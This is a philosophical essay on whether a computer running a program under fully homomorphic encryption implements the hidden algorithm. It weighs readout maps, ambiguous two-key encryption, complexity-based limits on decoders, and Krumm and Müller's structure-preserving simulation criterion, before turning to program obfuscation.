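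Decryption in schemes based on learning with errors (LWE) is close to linear. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the ciphertext, using the secret values as weights, and rounds the result. But the sum wraps around, which a linear map can't do.

If the whole readout has to be linear, no securely encrypted run implements anything we would find by decrypting it. This requirement is stronger than the condition in the formal definitions, which restrict only the translation and allow any map from each group to its value. A bitwise encrypted circuit needs no translation, so it satisfies that condition.

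The stronger condition is also hard to justify here. Geiger and colleagues explain that linear maps seem reasonable for brains and neural networks because if a linear rule can extract some information, later parts of the system can probably extract and use it easily too. The gates of an encrypted circuit work directly on the ciphertexts without extracting anything, so whether the next gate can use a bit doesn't depend on whether a linear rule could recover it.

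Even a linear map can find a variable that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. A linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation seemed to locate a variable that records whether to carry the one. Changing this variable changed the tens digit of the answer, as it should. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The map had linked a direction whose value happened to differ between carrying and non-carrying sums with an unrelated direction that pushed the answer up or down by ten. The model made little or no use of this link in its own arithmetic.

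A similar check on an encrypted circuit gives the opposite result. If someone replaces the ciphertext of a bit that affects the answer with an encryption of the opposite bit, the decrypted answer changes. The machine has no other copy of the bit to use instead, unless the circuit's designer provided one.

Geiger and colleagues accept the trivial result. They are inclined to say that a system implements an algorithm under any translation, because we could in principle use even a contrived translation to control the system. But contrived translations usually lack explanatory value, since they don't help us predict what the system will do in new situations. Decryption does have explanatory value for someone with the key, who can use the hidden algorithm to predict the decrypted answer for any input. The same explanation is nearly useless to an inspector without the key. Geiger and colleagues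 hold that whether an explanation is good depends on what its audience knows, so on their view the inspector's ignorance makes the explanation worse but doesn't affect whether the machine implements the algorithm.

### One ciphertext, two plaintexts

The secret key gives a map that passes these tests, but another key might give a second map that also passes. Key 89 comes close. Under it, the two-bit machine's starting state decrypts to (0, 1) and the next state to (1, 1), which is correct for a machine that started at (0, 1). That match is a coincidence, and at the following step the noise makes the state decrypt to (1, 1) when it should decrypt to (1, 0).

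Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, construct a case in which the second reading never fails. They remove the noise from the integer scheme, so that a ciphertext is *c* = *x* + *pq*, where *x* is the bit, *p* is a prime number that serves as the key, and *q* is any whole number except zero. Decrypting means taking the remainder after division by *p*. This is not secure, as they say, but it is homomorphic. With the keys 3 and 5, four numbers are enough to encrypt any combination of two bits:

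| Ciphertext | Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

The sequence 15, 6, 10, 16, 16, 15, 10, 6, 10 therefore decrypts to 001110101 with the key 3 and to 010110010 with the key 5. The same trick works for any two different primes and any two messages of equal length.

Wegloop and Vach then run a circuit of ten gates on this sequence. The machine computes *x* AND *y* as *xy*, NOT *x* as 1 − *x*, and *x* OR *y* as 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). One gate takes the OR of 15 and 6, which gives −69. With the key 3 this decrypts to 0, and with the key 5 it decrypts to 1, which are the right answers for 0 OR 0 and 0 OR 1. The final output is −1223600000. It decrypts to 1 with the key 3 and to 0 with the key 5, and each result matches what the circuit gives for the corresponding plaintext.

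They use this to argue against simulated consciousness. Suppose a program reproduces exactly how a certain person would respond to any video. In one video, someone asks the person's name. In another, a cat plays with yarn. The argument goes as follows:

1. Assume that a program that behaves exactly like a person also has the experiences that the person would have.
2. Encrypt the first video with one key and the second with another, choosing the numbers so that both give the same ciphertext.
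3. Run the program homomorphically on that ciphertext. Decrypting the output with the first key gives the person's response to the question, so by the assumption the run produced the experience of being asked for one's name.
4. Decrypting with the second key gives the person's response to the cat, so the run produced the experience of watching a cat.
5. It was the same run both times, and the two experiences are different. The assumption has led to a contradiction, so it is false.

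Step 5 assumes that the experience depends only on the program and the ciphertext, not on how someone produced the ciphertext. Wegloop and Vach argue that without this assumption, the same ciphertext could have come from a random number generator, and we would have no idea which history would produce the experience we wanted. They conclude that consciousness can't be simulated in either case.

### Two computations in one run

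The arithmetic suggests a less dramatic description of the machine. Its numbers hold two independent computations, one in their remainders after division by 3 and the other in their remainders after division by 5. By the Chinese remainder theorem, these remainders can occur in any combination, and together they fix a whole number up to multiples of 15. When we add or multiply two numbers, the result's remainder for 3 depends only on their remainders for 3, and the same goes for 5. The table above is a code for pairs of bits. Subtracting multiples of 15 from the final output leaves 10, the code for "1 in the first computation, 0 in the second".

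We can also intervene on one computation without changing the other. If we change the first ciphertext from 15 to 10, the bit it encrypts under the key 3 changes from 0 to 1, while the bit it encrypts under the key 5 stays at 0. The OR gate then outputs −44 instead of −69. With the key 3, −44 decrypts to 1, which is correct for 1 OR 0, and with the key 5 the output still decrypts to 1. Each computation separately passes the counterfactual test. Each also passes Chalmers's test of separate parts, since the bits of each plaintext are in different cells, though each cell also holds a bit of the other plaintext.

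Cryptographers deliberately use a version of the same theorem in many FHE schemes, with polynomials in place of whole numbers, to pack thousands of values into one ciphertext and process them all at once. Wegloop and Vach's machine is unusual only in that each computation has its own key. They more or less acknowledge the parallel when they remark that their method could simulate two video calls with no more evaluations of the program than one call would normally take.

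On this description, the run produces both the experience of the question and the experience of the cat, much as an ordinary computer might if it ran two copies of the program. That is a contradiction only if a single run can have just one content. If this means that a run can implement only one program, it is false of ordinary computers. Chalmers mentions that the machine on his desk is running a text editor and a clock program at the same time.

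The claim is more controversial when applied to minds. Oron Shagrir argues that if one system can implement several complex automata at once, and so perhaps have several minds, this undermines the thesis that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. Campero and colleagues report similar puzzles about a processor that alternates between the steps of two programs, such as whether the experiences would merge. In the ambiguous run, at least, neither simulated person's behaviour could reveal a merger, because neither computation affects the other.

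Wegloop and Vach consider replacing their first assumption with the principle that a computation creates every experience it "can be interpreted to simulate", and they agree that this would remove the contradiction. They reject the principle because it would also give experiences to a shaken box of sand. One could choose some yes-or-no facts about the grains whose values at the start spell out the first video, and wait until the values of the same facts spell out the person's response. With enough grains, some choice of facts will almost certainly work almost at once, because the number of possible choices grows much faster than the number of possible responses. The sand would then have the experience, along with a vast number of others. The same would be true of any computer, so nobody could set out to simulate one experience in particular.

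The sand, however, is the same kind of case as Putnam's rock. Someone must already know the person's response to choose the right facts about the grains, and the choice works for only one video. If the first video had been different, the same facts would almost certainly not have spelled out the right response. The keys 3 and 5, by contrast, work for every pair of videos. If we count only the readings that pass the counterfactual test, we can therefore accept both contents of the ambiguous run and reject the sand. Wegloop and Vach's objection applies to the principle as they word it, with no limit on interpretation, but not to this narrower version.

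The narrower version still has consequences that some people will find hard to accept. Every number also has a remainder after division by 2, and the gates work correctly for those remainders. The machine is therefore running a third, unintended computation on the plaintext 100001000. If the circuit simulates a person watching a video, it also simulates the same person watching something like static. The counterfactual test can't be the only restriction, because the clock and the dial satisfy it for automata without inputs, and the maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to random networks satisfy a version of it. Counting two or three contents in the ambiguous run, rather than an unlimited number, requires a further limit on the readout map.

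## How costly may the readout map be before it stops counting?

The readout maps used to interpret rocks and random networks as computers do much of the computing themselves. An obvious remedy is to limit how much computing a map may do. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) proposes such a limit, using the example of a waterfall that supposedly plays chess.

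### Using a waterfall to play chess

Each starting state of a waterfall leads to a final state, and if the laws of physics are reversible, no two starting states lead to the same one. Suppose we pick a large set of starting states and let each stand for a chess position. If we then label the final state that follows each of them with a good move from that position, the waterfall plays chess under these labels.

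To use the waterfall to choose chess moves, we would need one procedure for turning a position into a starting state and another for reading a move off the final state. Aaronson conjectures that these procedures would have to solve the chess problem themselves. More exactly, he conjectures that any chess program that consults the waterfall can be replaced by one that plays just as well, in about the same time and memory, without consulting it. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, however we describe it.

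Computer scientists face a similar difficulty when they compare how hard problems are. A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a procedure that solves A with the help of a black box that solves B. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions we can check in polynomial time, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Polynomial-time reductions can't pick out the hardest problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, because the reduction could ignore the black box and solve the problem by itself. Every problem in P would therefore count as one of the hardest. One standard remedy is to limit the reduction's working memory to about log *n* bits for an input of *n* symbols, which most researchers believe is too little to solve every problem in P.

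Aaronson applies the same rule to waterfalls. The claim that one computation is equivalent to another is empty unless we can carry out the translation in a model of computation too weak to solve either problem. How weak the model must be depends on the problem. Playing perfect chess on boards of any size provably takes more than polynomial time, so a polynomial-time translator can't be playing the game by itself. But such a translator could sort a list by itself, so sorting requires a stricter limit.

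The philosopher Jeff Buechner also appealed to complexity theory, objecting in his dissertation, *A Critical Examination of Hilary Putnam's Refutation of Computational Functionalism* (2003), that triviality arguments "fail to respect theorems of computability and computational complexity theory". *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism* (Hensel and Miłkowski 2014), a review of his later book, reports one version of the argument. If we allow any map at all, a physical system can compute every function in the same amount of time, which contradicts complexity theory's results on how long functions take to compute.

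Someone who accepts triviality could reply that those results assume ordinary ways of encoding inputs and outputs. In Aaronson's example, factoring is trivial if the numbers arrive already written as products of primes. Complexity theory therefore can't refute unrestricted maps by itself, but it does depend on restricting them. jessicata describes Buechner's restriction as allowing only computationally realistic interpretations. It rules out, for instance, interpreting a rock as solving the halting problem, because no computer can determine for every program whether it eventually stops.

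### A decoder that does all the work

In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) illustrate the problem with a machine whose tape holds the starting state of a universal computer, which can run any program. At each step, the machine writes another 1 after that state. To read the machine, a decoder counts the 1s and runs the universal computer from the starting state for that many steps. With this decoder, the machine "simulates" the universal computer even though it only counts steps.

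Cotler and Rezchikov exclude this decoder by requiring its running time to stay within some fixed function of its output's length. The decoder exceeds any such limit if the universal computer reaches a state that it never leaves, because the output then stays the same while the 1s accumulate and the decoder has more and more to do. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, suggest limiting the time or memory of both the encoder and the decoder, partly because in real applications we want to load inputs and read results quickly.

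Aaronson mentions FHE in his 2011 essay only to ask what it implies for debates about the meaning of computations. Part of the answer follows from the compactness of FHE, which lets the same small circuit decrypt each bit of output from a spam filter or a brain emulation. That circuit is far too small to be performing the emulation itself. It also satisfies Cotler and Rezchikov's requirement, because the work per bit of output is fixed for a given key.

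Very small algorithms are an exception. Decrypting a bit takes more work than the single XOR that the two-bit machine performs at each step, so the decoder could easily do that machine's computation itself. Aaronson's rule is most useful when the computation can grow while the readout stays small.

### Applying, describing and finding the map

This argument assumes that the decoder already has the secret key. Someone without the key might say that the readout map is extremely hard to compute, and in one sense that is also true. At least three kinds of difficulty are relevant.

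The first is the time it takes to *apply* the map, which is short when the key is built in.

We can also measure the map by the length of its description. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) defines for a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. For decryption, a general decryption program combined with the key is enough. A key for the integer scheme may have 10,000 bits. But key generation is an algorithm that turns random bits into keys, and software usually gets those bits from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long random-looking string. In that case, the program can regenerate the key from the seed, which typically has a few hundred bits. The description doesn't get longer if the encrypted memory grows or the run continues for another billion steps.

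The third measure is the time it takes to find the map. The owner only has to look up the key. Without the key, finding the map means breaking the encryption, which nobody can feasibly do if the scheme is secure. This time depends on what the searcher already knows, while the other two measures depend only on the map.

Whether the encrypted machine implements the hidden algorithm depends on which property of the readout map we limit. A limit on the time to apply the map allows decryption, as does a limit on description length that leaves a few hundred bits for the seed. A limit on the time to find the map rules out decryption for everyone who lacks the key.

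The proposals above don't all make this choice explicit. Aaronson wants it to be "possible to exhibit the equivalence" in a weak model of computation. A weak machine with the key built in can do the translation, but nobody without the key can produce that machine. Cotler and Rezchikov compare the encoder and decoder to laboratory apparatus, which someone must have built in a "known" way. That fits the key owner's decoder, but perhaps not a decoder whose key nobody knows.

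### A short program that searches for the key

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes that an interpretation must get the counterfactuals right, and that among rival interpretations we should prefer those with shorter descriptions, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. This helps with Putnam's rock, because its map is essentially a long list. But Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time, which has a strange consequence for encrypted runs.

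Suppose the machine keeps its public key in memory. With unlimited time, that is enough to recover the secret key. So instead of a map with the secret key built in, we can use a program that tries every key-generation seed until one produces that public key, then decrypts the rest of the memory.

The program contains no key and no seed, so its length doesn't depend on theirs. It would also work on any other machine that used the same scheme and kept its public key in memory. The program would take longer than the age of the universe to finish, but description length doesn't measure running time, so the penalty for the key almost disappears. For a seed of a few hundred bits, the saving may be small, since the search instructions add length too. For a key made from 10,000 independent random bits, the saving could be nearly 10,000 bits.

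The search works only if the program can recognise the right key. If the machine doesn't store a public key, the program needs another test, such as whether the decrypted memory contains readable English. If the hidden data is random, the program may have no way to recognise the key, and the description then has to include it. In the ambiguous run from Wegloop and Vach, both keys give sensible results, so the program would need about one extra bit to specify which to use.

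A measure that also counts running time restores the penalty. Leonid Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so every doubling of the time costs one more bit. Suppose the seed has *k* bits. A program with the seed built in has a cost of

*d* + *k* + log *t*,

where *d* is the length of the rest of the program and *t* is its running time. A program of length *s* that searches through all 2*ᵏ* seeds, spending time *u* on each, has a cost of

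*s* + log(2*ᵏu*) = *s* + *k* + log *u*.

The *k* bits saved in length are offset by a longer running time. The *speed prior*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for assigning probabilities to hypotheses, has a similar effect. It favours hypotheses that correspond to short, fast programs.

The penalty is smaller if there is an attack faster than trying every key. In the integer scheme, for example, guessing pairs of remainders takes about 2²⁰⁰ attempts. This adds about 200 bits to Levin's measure, plus a few dozen for the time each attempt takes, rather than the 10,000 bits of the key. The penalty for encryption is therefore roughly the logarithm of the number of steps in the best attack, as long as that logarithm is less than the length of the key or seed.

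Levin's measure is still too lenient to exclude decoders that perform the whole computation themselves. The decoder for the counting machine has a short program, and running the universal computer for a billion steps adds only about 30 bits. That is less than the penalty for an encrypted run, so a threshold high enough to accept the encrypted run would probably accept the counting machine too. Excluding the counting machine requires a separate limit on running time, which is harder to state precisely than it may seem.

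### Five cases

jessicata compares FHE, when the key is nearby, to a virtual machine. This is a program that imitates a whole computer, so that another operating system can run inside it. The comparison seems right for the time to apply the map, and roughly right for the other two costs. The table adds three cases in which at least one cost is very different. The entries for the encrypted cases follow from the definitions of the schemes.

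| Case | Time to apply the map | Length of its description | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Short | Short; it specifies where the imitated computer's memory is stored | Short for someone who can inspect the program |
| FHE, key at hand | Short | A decryption program plus a key or seed | Short |
| FHE, key erased | Short with the key built in | The same as with the key at hand | Infeasible |
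| Stored mind state under a one-time pad | Short with the pad built in | About as long as the mind state | No search can identify the right pad |
| Putnam's rock | Short if the map is a list | Grows with the length of the run | At least the time to work out the automaton's run and record the rock's states |

Erasing the key changes only how long it takes to find the map. Anyone who thinks this changes what the machine computes must therefore either treat that time as relevant or base the claim on something else. Whether erasing the key makes a difference to a mind in the machine is a further question.

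The map from the rock's states to the automaton's must either list the steps of the automaton's run or compute them. A list that pairs each rock state with an automaton state is quick to consult but gets longer with every step. If the rock contained a reliable clock, a short program could read the time and run the automaton for the right number of steps, but the program would be doing all the computing. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* makes this argument with a list of consecutive integers, which "implements" any machine if we pair each integer with one step of the machine's run.

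### A pad as long as the message

A *one-time pad* is a random string of bits, as long as the message, that the sender uses only once. To encrypt, the sender XORs each bit of the message with the corresponding bit of the pad. The recipient decrypts by XORing the encrypted message with the same pad. For example, the pad 1100 turns the message 1010 into 0110.

Someone who has only the ciphertext 0110 can't tell what the message was, even with unlimited time. The pad 1001 would decrypt it to 1111, and each of the other four-bit messages also has exactly one pad that produces it. If the ciphertext is a stored mind state, exactly one pad decrypts it to each possible mind state of that length. The choice of pad therefore supplies as much information as the mind state contains. We could get any mind state from any string of the right length by choosing the pad to suit, much as Putnam chose the map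 to suit the rock.

There are 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit seeds, so a short key gives at most 2²⁵⁶ ways of decrypting a machine's memory. A gigabyte of hidden memory, or 8 billion bits, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, and the seeds can produce only a minute fraction of them. If we tried every seed on randomly chosen ciphertexts, we would almost certainly not find a working brain emulation. If a seed does give one, most of the information must have come from the ciphertexts.

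The important difference is therefore the length of the key relative to the data, not whether the data looks random. If the sender had generated the pad from a 256-bit seed, the map would again have a short description. The map can also be short if the true pad is stored beside the ciphertext and we count both as part of the system, because it then only has to XOR the two strings. Even then, a stored mind state takes no steps, so a short map can show that the state is there to be read, but not that it implements an algorithm.

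### Lopez and Taylor on running time

In her post on encrypted minds, Jessica Taylor (jessicata) assumes that mental states supervene on physical ones, meaning that the physical facts fix the mental facts. She also assumes that there is a correct function from physical states to mental states, though it might be very hard to compute. In a comment on the post, Adele Lopez suggested leaving out consciousness and considering a simulated robot that has sensors and can reason about what they detect. The question is then how to get from the computer's physical state to the states of the sensors. Lopez expected that many functions would fit, but thought that in practice we could disregard the contrived ones because of the complexity of their descriptions.

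Taylor replied that her argument requires only that a correct function exist, not that anyone know it. If several functions are equally good, the indeterminacy might amount to a choice between them. Lopez doubted that a uniquely correct function could exist even in principle. For Lopez, such functions are part of an agent's prior beliefs about how its mind is connected to the world. Different agents would still mostly agree about what is real, because a preference for short descriptions constrains them so much.

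Taylor accepted this as a starting point and asked what an agent reasoning this way would believe about homomorphic encryption. An agent with unlimited computing power needs only the physical facts, since it can derive the hidden states from them. Agents with limited computing power have reason to penalise running time as well as description length, as the speed prior does. Taylor thinks they will tend to conclude that reality contains more information than microscopic physics, because deriving the hidden states from physics alone would take too long.

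The key-searching program supports Taylor's point that description length is not enough. Lopez's test excludes the rock, but it barely distinguishes data that anyone can read from data that would take longer than the age of the universe to decrypt. It also does not exclude the counting machine.

Taylor's further conclusion is less secure. An agent that penalises running time doesn't have to believe in a slow search, because it can believe in a fast map with the key built in, which adds a few hundred bits to its hypothesis. Including the key as an extra fact about reality would add about as many. Taylor's hypothesis would have an advantage if a short general law specified the hidden states of every encrypted machine, since the agent would then not have to specify each key separately.

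## Can "simple to read out" be defined so that it gives the right verdicts?

A good limit on the readout map would rule out machines that only count but allow machines that really run a program, however strangely they store their data. The physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller tried to define such a limit in their work on free will, and an encrypted machine was one of their main obstacles.

In *Free agency and determinism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) imagine a cook named John who decides every morning what to make for breakfast. Some mornings he thinks of his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, researchers scan his home and his brain, and lock the data in a safe with a computer that simulates what will happen next. The computer correctly predicts the omelette. The researchers might then tell John that his memories that morning made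 no difference, since the previous night's data already settled what he would cook.

Krumm and Müller reply that this depends on how the computer got its answer. Suppose any computer would have to go through a copy of John's memories to predict the omelette. Then John, understood as a pattern of thoughts and feelings rather than a particular brain, is the source of the choice both in his brain and in the computer. They call this *computational sourcehood*. It doesn't matter whether the computer finishes before breakfast or years later, because the claim is about what the simulation must contain.

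A machine that reproduces another machine's outputs doesn't always have to simulate it step by step. For example, a program might find the 2ⁿth prime number, where *n* is the length of its input, and then halt without printing anything. A machine that recognises this program can halt immediately and still reproduce its output. Krumm and Müller therefore conjecture that step-by-step simulation is unavoidable only for a large class of programs, which excludes trivial and extremely wasteful ones. They don't settle the conjecture, but to state it they have to define step-by-step simulation, which amounts to defining implementation for the case where one machine runs on another.

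### Reading one run off another

The definition uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on endless tapes according to a finite table of rules. A machine's *configuration* is a complete description of it at one moment, including its internal state, what is on its tapes, and which cells it is reading. Machine B simulates machine A if some function from a chosen class of "simple" functions recovers A's run from B's in this way:

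1. Give both machines the same input.
2. Apply the function to each of B's configurations in turn. Each time, it returns either a configuration of A or the verdict "not valid".
3. Discard the "not valid" results. The rest must be exactly A's configurations, in the right order.

The same function has to work for every input. Discarding some results lets B take many steps for each of A's, which earlier definitions of simulation did not allow. Krumm and Müller also require that applying one simple function after another gives a simple function, so if C simulates B and B simulates A, then C simulates A. Everything also simulates itself, and a relation with these two properties is called a *preorder*.

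A standard textbook *universal* machine, which can run any other machine's program, illustrates the intended sense of "simple". When it runs a machine A, its tape holds A's table of rules, current internal state and tape contents, with markers between them. To find A's configuration, the readout function only has to go to the right markers and translate what is there. A definition must still specify which other functions count as simple.

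### When a clock simulates everything

Suppose only the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, counts as simple. Then B simulates A only if the two machines have the same configuration at every moment. Even the textbook machine fails this test, because its tape holds A's table of rules as well as A's data.

Now suppose that a function is simple if it is *total computable*, meaning that some program can compute it for every possible argument. Krumm and Müller consider a *clock*, which ignores its input and, like Cotler and Rezchikov's counting machine, only writes another 1 at each step. Here too the readout function can do all the computing, so the clock simulates every Turing machine. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) adapts a similar example to cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by the same local rule. Even a trivial automaton then simulates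 a universal machine if nothing limits the readout function.

Limiting the readout function's running time doesn't rule out the clock either, even with the strictest limit that seems reasonable. That limit is *linear* time, a fixed multiple of the amount of data in the configuration, since the function needs about that long just to read it. After a million steps, the clock's tape holds a million 1s. The readout function carries out the entire simulation of A itself, moving past one 1 for each step it performs, so it takes about a million steps to process about a million symbols, which is within the limit.

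This works because the clock writes its count with far more symbols than it needs. In binary, a million would take only 20 digits, and a function that spent a million steps on 20 digits would be far over the limit. Cotler and Rezchikov's limit also removes the benefit of a long tape, because that limit depends on the length of the decoder's output.

### A universal machine with a masked tape

A time limit can also exclude a machine that plainly runs A. To show this, Krumm and Müller modify a textbook universal machine so that it hides nearly all of A's work tape. They assign each cell a masking bit from a sequence that takes exponential time to compute. A theorem of complexity theory guarantees that there are sequences whose *n*th bit some program can compute in about 2²ⁿ steps, although no program gets every bit right in about 2ⁿ steps.

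At the start of each simulated step, the cell that A is working on is readable and the machine has masked the others. It then does the following:

1. It looks up the current symbol in A's table of rules, to find out what to write and which way to move.
2. It computes the masking bits of the current cell and of the next one.
3. It XORs the new symbol with the first masking bit and stores the result. It XORs the contents of the next cell with the second masking bit, which makes that cell readable.
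4. It erases everything it wrote down while computing the masking bits.

The machine leaves blank cells blank and does not mask A's input or output, so it gives the same outputs as an ordinary universal machine. It takes vastly longer, but it applies A's rules to A's symbols in A's order. It is hard to see what more it could do to count as running A. But a function that reads A's configuration from a single configuration of this machine has to unmask every cell except one or two. Krumm and Müller conclude that no function we would ordinarily call simple can do this.

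They call this an informal argument, because a full proof would be very cumbersome, and they list three assumptions. The assumptions need only hold for one suitable program A.

- *The function doesn't run ahead.* There is a readout function that, for some input and many steps, reads the result of a step after the masked machine has carried it out and before it completes the next one. Without this assumption, the function might do the simulation itself, as it does with the clock.
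- *The machine's other data doesn't help.* Recovering A's configuration from everything in the machine is essentially as hard as recovering it from the masked copy.
- *There is no way round the masking.* If A were the clock, the function could count the cells that are not blank and write a 1 in each. A program that counts in binary is a better choice, because for long stretches its configurations differ only in the bits on its tape.

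The third assumption is plausible for binary counting. A fast readout function would turn masked tapes into unmasked ones, and comparing the two would reveal the masking bits. That would be a fast way to compute the bits, but Krumm and Müller chose them because they can't be computed quickly.

The first two assumptions are more delicate. The masked machine keeps A's program and input in readable form, so anyone who knew how many steps had passed could recompute A's tape by running A. Krumm and Müller therefore stipulate that the machine has no step counter. Adding a counter that wrote a 1 for every step would make the machine pass the linear-time test the same way the clock does, even though the counter plays no part in the simulation.

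A linear time limit thus accepts the clock, which doesn't run A, and rejects the masked machine, which does. Loosening the limit doesn't solve the problem, even if we measure it as Cotler and Rezchikov do. To accept the masked machine, we would have to allow the decoder exponential time, which is enough for the decoder itself to run any program with *n* bits of memory for 2ⁿ steps. A machine that only stored the program's starting state and advanced an *n*-bit counter would then count as running the program. This would apply to every program anyone has ever run, since every real computer has a fixed amount of memory.

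### Encrypted memory and encrypted computation

Unlike FHE, the masked machine decrypts each symbol before working on it, much as a laptop with an encrypted disk decrypts a file before opening it. Someone who recorded every symbol from the beginning, before the machine masked it, would have a complete copy of A's tape without unmasking anything. Krumm and Müller's definition doesn't allow for such a record, because the readout function takes only one configuration at a time as input. Recording symbols this way wouldn't work against FHE, because no hidden symbol ever appears in readable form.

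An FHE machine is much easier to read than the masked machine for someone who has the key. The masked machine has no key, and a readout function must compute its endless sequence of masking bits one by one. An FHE machine's key has a fixed length, and a function with the key built in can decrypt the memory in time proportional to the memory's size. That meets the linear limit that excludes the masked machine. (The definition needs a small change to allow for the FHE machine's encrypted input, which Cotler and Rezchikov's definition already handles by including an encoder.) The argument about the masked machine therefore doesn't show that encrypted runs in general lack a simple readout, because it applies only to machines whose readout map is slow to apply. An FHE machine's map is slow to find without the key, but it can be applied quickly once it is known.

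The result for FHE also depends on whether we treat the key as part of the machine or part of the input. If the machine always uses the same key, one fast function with that key built in can read out every run, as the definition requires. If every run uses new keys, the function would have to decrypt all the runs without any of the secret keys built in, which would mean breaking the encryption. The machine's operations are the same in both cases, so it would be odd if how we treat the key changed what the machine computes. We can avoid the problem by applying the definition separately for each key.

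### From simplicity to structure

Krumm and Müller respond to their two examples by dropping the requirement that the readout function be simple. They suggest that the clock's readout function is unacceptable because it doesn't preserve structure, however long it takes to compute. Suppose a machine's current configuration stands for some configuration of A. A readout function is *structure-preserving* if, for every configuration of A close to that one, perhaps differing in a single bit, some configuration close to the machine's current one stands for it. Such a function may be arbitrarily hard to compute.

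We can see why the clock fails if A is a program that counts in binary. The numbers 1,048,576 and 1,572,864 differ in only one binary digit, but the clock has to write at least half a million more 1s to get from the configuration representing the first to the one representing the second. No closer configuration represents the second number, because A never returns to a number it has passed.

Krumm and Müller give a more general argument for the case where A is a universal machine. For each length *n*, they choose the *n*-bit input that makes A print the longest output before halting. Its length grows faster than any computable function of *n*. Flipping any one bit of the output gives a configuration very close to the original, so A's configuration has one such neighbour for each bit of output. The clock has fewer than about 2ⁿ⁺³ᵏ configurations within *k* changes of its current one. If *n*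 is 20 and *k* is 10, this limit is about 2⁵⁰. If the output has more bits than that, some one-bit change to A's configuration has no counterpart within ten changes of the clock's.

The masked machine passes easily, because flipping a bit on A's tape corresponds to flipping the bit in the same position on the masked tape, whatever the masking bit is. The exponential time it takes to read the tape no longer matters.

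FHE also passes if the scheme encrypts one bit at a time, because changing one bit of the plaintext then requires changing only one ciphertext. In the integer scheme, adding or subtracting 1 flips the hidden bit, so changing the last binary digit of the ciphertext is enough. In learning with errors, flipping the bit means adding half the wrap-around number to the right-hand side of one equation. If the wrap-around number is a power of 2, this also changes just one binary digit. Inspectors can make these changes without the key, so this structure is present even for someone who can't read the data.

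### What counts as close?

All these results depend on a measure of distance, and the obvious one, which compares two codes position by position, gives strange results. Krumm and Müller's example of a textbook machine writes each symbol on A's tape as a row of 1s, with one 1 for the symbol 0 and two for the symbol 1, and puts a 0 between the rows. The tape 0, 0, 0 becomes 10101, and the tape 1, 0, 0 becomes 110101. Changing the first symbol pushes everything after it one position to the right, so the two codes differ everywhere except in the first position. On a tape of a thousand 0s, the same change would affect about two thousand positions. By this measure, the machine that inspired the definition doesn't preserve structure. A measure that counts an insertion as a single change would solve this particular problem.

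Other ways of storing data cause problems that are harder to fix. Suppose we alter the masked machine to encrypt A's tape in blocks of a million cells, keeping only the block in use readable. Suppose the cipher, like any good block cipher, changes about half of the encrypted block when one bit of the original block changes. The machine still runs A step by step, but a one-bit change to a stored block now corresponds to about half a million changes. Counting each block as one unit would reduce this to one change, but if a unit can be as large as the machine's entire memory, any two configurations are close and the test excludes nothing. FHE schemes that pack thousands of values into one ciphertext raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

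A clock can also pass the test if the program hardly mixes its data. For example, a program might rotate a ring of 1,000 bits by one place at each step and keep no record of where the ring started. A clock that stores the starting ring can simulate this program, and flipping one bit of the ring at any later time corresponds to flipping one stored bit. This result may be right, because programmers often rotate a list by leaving the entries in place and moving a pointer, and the clock's count serves as that pointer.

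Krumm and Müller doubt that counting differing bits will be the best measure. They suggest looking for some kind of "functional similarity", which might depend on the machine and might require more abstract mathematics, such as category theory. The first version of their paper, Krumm and Müller (2021), *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, already ended with this proposal, and the journal version, Krumm and Müller (2023), *Free Agency and Determinism*, still leaves "close" undefined. A later paper on free will, *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026), discusses computational sourcehood but says that its own criterion does not refine their preorder. It objects instead that even if nobody could predict an agent without simulating it, this would not make the agent the source of an act that a complete earlier mechanism had already fixed.

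We can make "functional similarity" more precise by calling two configurations close if they differ in one component that the program can change separately. Structure preservation then resembles Chalmers's requirement that separate parts of the machine correspond to separate parts of the computation. It is weaker in one respect, because it requires only that a suitable neighbouring configuration exists, not that the machine would continue correctly from there. Cotler and Rezchikov's definition does require this, since every machine state that decodes to a given state of A must lead to one that decodes to A's next state. Bitwise FHE meets both conditions as long as the noise stays within its limit, and so does the masked machine if we allow its decoder enough time.

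## What changes when the program is obfuscated instead of encrypted?

Unlike a program running under FHE, an obfuscated program takes readable inputs and gives readable outputs without a key. Buterin describes this in *Obfuscation* (2026) as "hiding the code, not the data".

In an example from *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), Alice has discovered a fast way to factor large numbers. She wants to sell Bob a program that breaks RSA, a cipher that relies on factoring being hard, without giving him the factoring method. If she obfuscates the program, Bob can run it on his own computer as often as he likes, and she hopes he won't be able to extract the part that factors.

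With FHE, decryption provides a readout map from the machine's states to those of the hidden algorithm. With obfuscation, Bob gets no such map, and Alice may not have one either, so it is less clear what would make his copy an implementation of her algorithm.

### Why a perfect black box is impossible

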